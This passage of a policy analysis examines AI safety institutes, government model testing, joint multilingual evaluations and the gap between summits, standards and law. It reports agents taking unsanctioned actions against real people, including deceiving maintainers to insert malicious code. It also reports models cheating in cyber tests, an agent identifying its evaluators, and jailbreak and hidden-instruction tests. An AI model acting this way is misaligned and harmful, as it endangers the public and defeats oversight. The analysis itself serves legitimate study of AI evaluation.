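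The American official said that an American review had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is consistent with UK AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable only if American officials had finished with those models first. The dispute may therefore have been about who tests first, which matters when time is short. If American testers took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the company released its model on day 32, British testers would have about a day.

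The critics expect developers to cut off a tester who embarrasses them, but in this episode the pressure came from Washington, and nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had complained about UK AISI. MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee had warned in July that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology. The Surrey researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. A written guarantee would make another interruption more embarrassing for Washington, but might not make one less likely in a crisis.

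Britain regained its access by persuasion. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles III. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By December UK AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the access appears real, at least for OpenAI's models.

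### The American centre moves closer to the White House

The American centre doesn't have to worry about foreign governments but has had a chaotic year. The government fired one head within days, and the successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In late July the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found less capable in cyber tests than the leading closed American models. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News. A halt in publication is a more serious problem than the lack of a permanent director, because a body that can't block a release has little influence beyond its published findings.

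ABC News compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its data, so a family can avoid a legal car that did badly, and the manufacturer has a reason to improve it. A bank choosing between two AI models can't use test results that only officials and developers have seen.

In October the news website The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to CNA, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The later report that staff had to answer informally to a White House office also relies on unnamed sources,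 two former officials. The two accounts are consistent, but the White House has not confirmed the details.

Politico reported that Cairncross's office also asked developers to withhold models from Britain. If both reports are accurate, the same office supervises American testers and influences when British testers can start.

The planned move adds to critics' fear that political staff could soften findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News she hopes nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will carry out such policy for the public's benefit. Political pressure would be hard to detect, because outsiders could not compare the testers' draft with what reached the president.

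The opposite view is that independence is worth little if nobody listens. Even an excellent warning from a scientist at NIST might take weeks to pass through the Commerce Department, while the same scientist working for Cairncross could phone the developer that afternoon. That speed could matter because the centre has a role in the government's framework for testing models before release.

Both effects could be real, but the argument for more influence would be stronger if the centre still published its findings. UK AISI is also part of a government department, and its directors write to the prime minister, yet it has published unwelcome results about named models from companies it depends on. So a testing body can be close to politicians without being silenced, but if it keeps its findings secret, the public can't tell whether it has been.

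### How much a test can prove

Even an independent body with legal powers would have to work with imperfect evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a network during a test can do at least that. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have got the best out of it.

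The December result shows how much a finding depends on test conditions. UK AISI built "Zero Energy", a simulated company with separate corporate, management and research systems, and told the models only to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research it had not seen in earlier tests.

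But several conditions made the attack easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the company had automated protection but no people defending it. Some Windows security features were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

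OpenAI could reasonably object that its customers never get the model without its safeguards. Testers who can only persuade need an answer to that objection, and so would a regulator defending a ban in court. Both would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on and try to get around them.

This takes time, and outside evaluators often get only brief access and limited technical information. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to succeed, so a tester with one week of access could complete only three such runs in sequence. Running several copies at once would help, but testers would still have no more time to understand a surprising result and design a better test. UK AISI has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power,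 so a hurried test with a low computing limit could make a model look safer than it is.

A model may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed some of its research history. A model would need to recognise its testers before it could hide dangerous behaviour from them. This agent could recognise them, though the test doesn't show that it behaved better because of what it had learned.

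Scores can be too high as well. In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove may get full marks without having the skill being tested. Testers therefore also have to read what the model did, which takes still more of their limited time.

### When a British test affected real people

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous. In late July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

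In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the process. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do, so the agents did not break out of their test environment. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some runs led them to believe they could not solve the task as intended. The institute doesn't know when, or whether, the agents understood that their targets were real.

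The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the public versions of these models would do the same. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs, but most of the actions came from a single agent pursuing one plan. Still, the incident shows that a state testing body can put the public at risk while trying to protect it. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the institute's security staff did not notice unusual data transfers until 28 July. They then stopped the runs within about an hour.

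UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For part of that month, Britain therefore lacked both Anthropic's newest Mythos model and some of the tests it would have wanted to run on the model.

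This pause would have been much harder to manage if British law had required a full UK AISI test before every frontier model launch. Ministers would have had to either keep new models off the market for about two months or let companies release them without the most important cyber tests.

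## Whether the strategies support or undercut one another

Few governments rely on a single strategy. Britain hosts meetings, tests models and pays for work on standards, and the EU does all of this alongside a binding law. Supporters think each strategy helps the next. Leaders at a summit agree to set up testing institutes, which learn to test by working on real models and comparing results. Once the institutes agree on a method, a standards committee writes it down. Legislators can then refer to the standard and don't have to work out details such as how many attempts a model should get in a test.

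Belfield extends this sequence to the release of a model. Companies would first share their own safety tests with the government. Institutes would then run independent tests, using methods they develop alongside NIST and the European standards organisations. Eventually, regulators could use the results to decide whether a high-risk model may be released, and demand more tests or stronger safeguards if it isn't safe enough.

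Sceptics expect the strategies to hinder one another, because all of them need the same few experts and a government that has already taken a voluntary step has an excuse not to go further. The International Network, in which national institutes test models together, is a good case for checking whether the strategies hinder or support one another, because it is meant to turn what summits started into methods that others can use.

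### How the summits led to the International Network

The summits helped create AI safety institutes. TIME traces the first two to the Bletchley summit, where the British and American governments each announced one. At Seoul six months later, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to connect them. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement behind the network, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes them as potential members, but they did not join at the start. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member.

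The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), first chaired by the United States, set out in its mission statement to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members may share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so none has to show the others its findings. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* reports that the members also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including reproducibility. They presented these as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

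In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Earlier that year, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) had described a wider trend of governments putting AI adoption ahead of safety and renaming their institutes.

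The new name may have helped to keep the Trump administration in the group. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Without the United States, the network would lack the government closest to most frontier developers, so keeping it in was probably worth the change of name.

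### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint testing exercises. The main purpose was to find out how to test together, and anyone could download most of the models they tested.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Participants | The United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from other members | All ten members; the United States helped with the cyber analysis | Nine members, without the United States |
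| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, tested as agents |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | Ten, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Nine, including Hindi and Korean |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | More than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, plus cyber tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, plus 119 hacking tasks |

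In the first exercise, Singapore's testers found that the model answered 89.9% of the mathematics questions correctly, while the American testers put the figure at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how the teams' software read the answers and how much space it gave the model to reason. After the teams debugged their code together, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

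The gap on reading comprehension came from differences in method, not from an error. The American team wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. If a law had banned models that scored above 80, the same model would have been illegal in the United States and legal in the other two countries.

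This is a strong argument for a common method, but also for not adopting one too early. The three teams noticed the faults in the mathematics test because they worked separately and got different answers. If they had all used the same faulty software from the start, they would have agreed on a wrong number.

For the second exercise, members translated harmful requests and checked whether the models' responses were acceptable. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

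The testers also had a language model grade the answers and compared its grades with those of human reviewers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

Britain led the cyber tests in this exercise. Its testers gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and ran it 130,000 times on a French set of cyber prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking any of the results as a sign that a model is "unsafe or appropriate for release".

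The third exercise moved on to agents. In one kind of task, a user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In another, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using its tools incorrectly, so the second agent did not necessarily cause harm in the other 77%.

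Canada's testers also found that, when the user's own request was harmless, agents were more likely to resist hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. A regulator who looked only at the pass rate would have wrongly concluded that the agents had better safeguards in Farsi. The testers expect these agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

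In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 hacking tasks. Doubling the limit on how much a model could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. By 2026 UK AISI was allowing 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attack on a company network. A standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million in 2025 would soon have understated what the best models could do.

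No fourth exercise appears to have followed. Britain and the United States tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but a test by two members is easier to arrange than one by ten.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed about evaluations, based partly on a meeting in San Diego two months earlier. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should:

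- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- describe their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as a model's best possible performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
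- show how uncertain the results are and whether they are likely to hold outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritise when money and staff are short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

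The eight points are sensible, but they are only principles, so the three teams in the first exercise could have followed all of them and still reported three different reading scores. Even careful testers don't always follow them. In the detailed results of the third exercise, one model gets worse when testers make its answers more random, but the summary of key findings attributes this to the other model.

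The guidance that followed in July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), is more practical. It recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way, though the instructions may differ if the aim is to get the best out of each model. It also recommends checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. Both recommendations address problems that the joint exercises revealed, so the step from shared tests to a shared method has begun to work.

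But the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of what they can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and how to interpret the results. These are the hardest parts of frontier safety and the ones where governments most need a common method. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention next.

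### Has a standards body taken it up?

The clearest connection to a standards body runs in the opposite direction. NIST, a national standards agency, supplied much of the testing method, and the Network gave it international support. NIST had already drafted a guide to automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, and was taking public comments on it until the end of March. It wrote that the February consensus reflected many of the American centre's efforts, including this draft. The Network's July guidance also builds on the draft.

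It is unclear whether the international committee SC 42 or Europe's JTC 21 is using the guidance. In its July announcement, the Network stressed the need to coordinate with standards bodies but named none that had adopted its work. JTC 21 also had no formal reason to start using it, because by October the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

Other organisations have used the Network's work. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the guidance to evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the joint tests when discussing how safeguards weaken in other languages. The forum is an industry body, so developers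 may act on this finding before any committee turns it into a standard.

The law also came before a standard. The EU's Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, seven months before the consensus and a year before the guidance. The guidance cites the Code, which requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't an accident of how the testers set up the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. In Europe, lawmakers and the Code's drafters decided what a good evaluation must achieve, and testers are now working out how to achieve it.

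This order is probably better for frontier AI than the tidier one supporters describe. If the EU had waited for a finished standard before imposing duties, developers would still have none. But companies have to interpret general requirements themselves until testers develop ways to check them.

### How the strategies compete

Joint testing takes a lot of staff time. The report on the third exercise lists 70 contributors, who had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools and then check what the agents did. An expert who spends a month on this can't spend it testing an unreleased model or drafting a standard. Nobody has shown that joint testing delayed a particular standard, but budgets have to cover it as well as the other work. The American centre has $10 million a year to evaluate models, help industry develop voluntary standards and take part in the Network.

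France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Following this advice would also reduce competition between the strategies. A test that helps a developer repair a safeguard and gives a standards committee a proven method is worth more than one whose results nobody uses.

Another danger is forum shopping, in which a government or company chooses the venue with the mildest rules. Fuelle and Lang recommend that governments and companies work through several forums, including the OECD, the International Network and the UN, to keep their approaches compatible. But having several forums also lets a government avoid a demanding one and still claim to cooperate. The closest example is the United States, which stayed out of the Paris statement in 2025, accepted the looser New Delhi declaration in 2026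 and then wrote its own Accord with six companies. The example is imperfect because the Paris statement contained no strict rules on frontier risks either.

Developers have less room to choose a jurisdiction with lenient rules when a law applies based on where their models are offered. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it could escape its duties under EU law only by keeping its models out of Europe.

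Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, most clearly in the American threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA may have the best cyber tests in the world, but a committee can't standardise a classified test, and an ally can't check its own results against it. The American centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Even the Network's report on its third exercise does not name the models, although the members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation.

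*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) on behalf of the country's AI safety institute, suggests a way to limit the damage. Evaluators would be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as successful jailbreaks or questions about weapons. That would be enough for a standard that specifies only the method of a cyber test. UK AISI already publishes much of its method, but the NSA would first have to accept that its own method is less sensitive than its tasks.

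Voluntary schemes can also weaken the case for laws. Britain is the clearest example, because its AI minister treats legislation as a fallback if voluntary testing fails. UK AISI's success was not the original reason for the delay in legislating, but it has made the delay easier to defend, because ministers can point to tests the institute has run on real models.

### One danger, from summit to law

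Cyber capability shows how far the strategies have got when they all address the same danger. Governments named it as a special concern at Bletchley in November 2023, and UK AISI's evaluations began the same month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cyber capability is also the only main frontier risk on which the Network has jointly tested dangerous skills. The table shows what each instrument adds and whether it sets a level at which a developer must not release a model.

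| Instrument | What it does about cyber capability | Level at which release must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Names cybersecurity as a special concern | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies promise to set thresholds for severe risks | Each company sets its own |
| International Network's joint tests, 2025 | Compare ways to measure hacking skills | None |
| UK AISI's tests since 2023 | Measure how far models get in simulated attacks | None, because UK AISI has no veto |
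| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Requires developers to test for cyber offence and define tiers of capability | The developer's own, which it must justify to the AI Office |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Sets a classified threshold for voluntary early access | None |

None of these texts sets a common, public threshold at which release must stop. When two OpenAI models took over UK AISI's best-defended simulated network in December 2026, the result did not by itself oblige anyone to delay or withdraw a model. The European Commission can restrict a model that poses a serious risk, but it would have to show that risk for each model.

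Governments have known about this gap since Seoul, where ministers promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference similarly recommended testing before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance for risks whose consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse. Chinese experts led much of the work behind that recommendation, so the idea has support on both sides of the main geopolitical divide, but nobody has yet set a numerical threshold.

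Suppose governments wanted to stop the general release of any model that can take over a defended company network in at least half of its attempts. The institutes would have to agree on the network, the number of attempts, the computing limit and whether the safeguards are on. Otherwise, differences between their methods could decide whether a model passed, as in the reading test. Even with an agreed method, ministers or legislators would still have to choose whether the threshold should be half of the attempts or one in ten.

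A good objection to any such limit is that a model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find weaknesses before a criminal does. A complete ban would keep this tool from defenders. A threshold could instead trigger a restricted release, with hospitals, banks and software makers getting the model first. The American framework already does something like this through its trusted partners, though it is voluntary.

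### When one strategy helps another

The strategies have helped one another most when someone was responsible for acting on the previous result. When the Bletchley summit met, Britain had a taskforce ready to become an institute, and the Seoul statement led to a network with a chair and a first meeting within six months. Ministers also promised shared thresholds by a set date, but no institution was responsible for producing them, and the ministers missed the deadline.

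It also helps when the same people work on more than one strategy. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the office was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests. The office did this work about a year before it gained the legal power to evaluate models. Officials who have found faults in their own hacking tests are better able to notice faults in a developer's tests, and British testers who work with a regulator learn what evidence it needs.

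Publishing test methods matters more for helping the strategies support one another than for any single test, because others can't use a method they aren't allowed to read. For example, the American centre could do excellent work for the White House in secret, but Europe's standards committee would learn nothing from it.

A voluntary scheme is more likely to lead to a law if the government states in advance what would count as failure. At present, British ministers can decide when voluntary testing has failed. Britain could announce, for example, that it will introduce a bill if a developer releases two frontier models in a year without giving UK AISI early access. Developers would then have a stronger reason to cooperate, and ministers would find it harder to postpone a decision on legislation.
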